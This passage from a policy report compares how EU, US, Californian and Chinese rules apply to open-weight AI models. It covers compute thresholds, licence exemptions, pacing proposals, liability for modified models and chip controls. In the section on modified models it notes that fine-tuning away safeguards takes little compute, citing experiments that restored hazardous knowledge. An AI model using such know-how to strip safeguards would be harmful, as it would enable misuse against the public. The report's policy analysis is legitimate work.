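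The exact threshold also affects which models a rule covers. In June, Anthropic proposed covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). The government could have blocked or delayed the deployment of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, so the rule would not have covered that model even if Moonshot had been an American company with enough revenue.

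On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. The legislation would let the government block risky training. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself (Parekh, 2026).

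For an open-weight developer, the assessments and outside tests would matter most, because they could reveal a danger while the developer still had the only copy. The speed limit would be harder to apply. If Meta published a model and then waited 90 days before using it in its own research, a competitor could download the model on the first day and use it in research immediately, unless the law bound that competitor too. This gap would be small as long as the leading companies have better closed models of their own, but it would become serious if someone published the world's strongest model.

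Pacing might help open-weight developers commercially. Discussing an earlier version of the idea, a post written on Anthropic's behalf and reproduced by The Code argues that slowing only the best models would let the others catch up. That may well be true, but catching up would also shorten their lag behind the best models, which gives defenders time to prepare.

### The EU's exemption and where it ends

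The European Union has the most detailed law on the subject. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users. Meta's Llama models are therefore not exempt, because their licence has a 700-million-user rule, although anyone can download the weights. Training data and code do not have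 to be public, so the EU's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on factors such as its abilities or number of users. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

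Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Neither the code nor the guidelines bind companies or courts, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls them the most authoritative interpretation available short of a court ruling. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release and stresses safeguards and documentation beforehand. Under the code, a developer need not protect a model's weights against theft if a more capable model is already available for download. This rule is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of models already available, so the threshold for requiring protection rises as more capable open-weight models are released.

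Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. With a closed model, a recall works much as Lutnick's letter did. With an open-weight model, the developer can delete its own files and stop offering the model in Europe, but copies on private computers remain. The fine still gives developers a reason to be careful before publishing.

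### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become legally responsible for it in the EU. Under the guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

The threshold exempts thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary work. It also exempts most people who remove safeguards, because removing them takes little computing. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous knowledge with about 1/1,800 as much text as the models had seen in pre-training. Computing rises in proportion to the amount of text, so that attempt used about 1/600 of the computing that would make someone the developer of a new model. A person who uses the resulting model in an attack can still be prosecuted,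 but only if the police find them.

### Two models under the same rules

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Large 4 show how much depends on licences and computing. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0 three days after the EU's duties began. It used roughly 210,000 processor-hours to train it. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the top speed of those processors for ordinary training, that allows:

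210,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 7.6 × 10²³ operations

This is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Mistral's Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for each token. The EU and California set their thresholds in training operations, not parameters. By the usual formula, which uses active parameters, training Large 4 would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 processors. If each averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is plausible for recent processors, they would have needed about 30 days to reach the EU's threshold and ten months to reach California's. Large 4 is therefore probably above the EU's threshold and below California's.

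| Rule | gpt-oss-20b | Mistral Large 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU technical documentation | Exempt | Required, because the licence limits commercial hosting |
| EU copyright policy and summary of training content | Required | Required |
| EU testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Not required | Probably required |
| California's risk summary for a new model | Not required | Probably not required |
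| US review before release | Open models excluded | Open models excluded |

The EU's rules require much more of Mistral than of OpenAI in this case, which fits the difference in the two models' abilities. But the threshold is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, which also has about a trillion parameters, falls below the threshold.

Chinese developers must also follow China's 2023 measures on generative AI services, which apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for dangerous abilities.

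### Clouds, chips and defences

Few individuals can run a trillion-parameter model at home, so rules for cloud companies could still reach some people who have downloaded one. In 2025, the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. A host facing that liability would watch its customers closely. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. That requirement would have missed most misuse of published weights, because an attacker who only wants to run GLM-5.3 can rent a single server, as thousands of honest customers do.

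Chip controls act earlier, by limiting developers' access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

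The rule cannot undo the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could delay a successor that would be better at hacking. That delay would also hold back the successor's benefits, including for defenders such as Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. The rule does not cover models that American or European companies publish.

Defensive measures still work after a model has been downloaded, whichever model an attacker has. Trump's June 2026 order set up a clearing house to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also made it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. In biology, a person with a modified model and no safeguards would still need materials such as synthetic DNA. The 2025 Action Plan would require federally funded institutions to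 buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers.

Amodei doubts that defence can keep up in biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.
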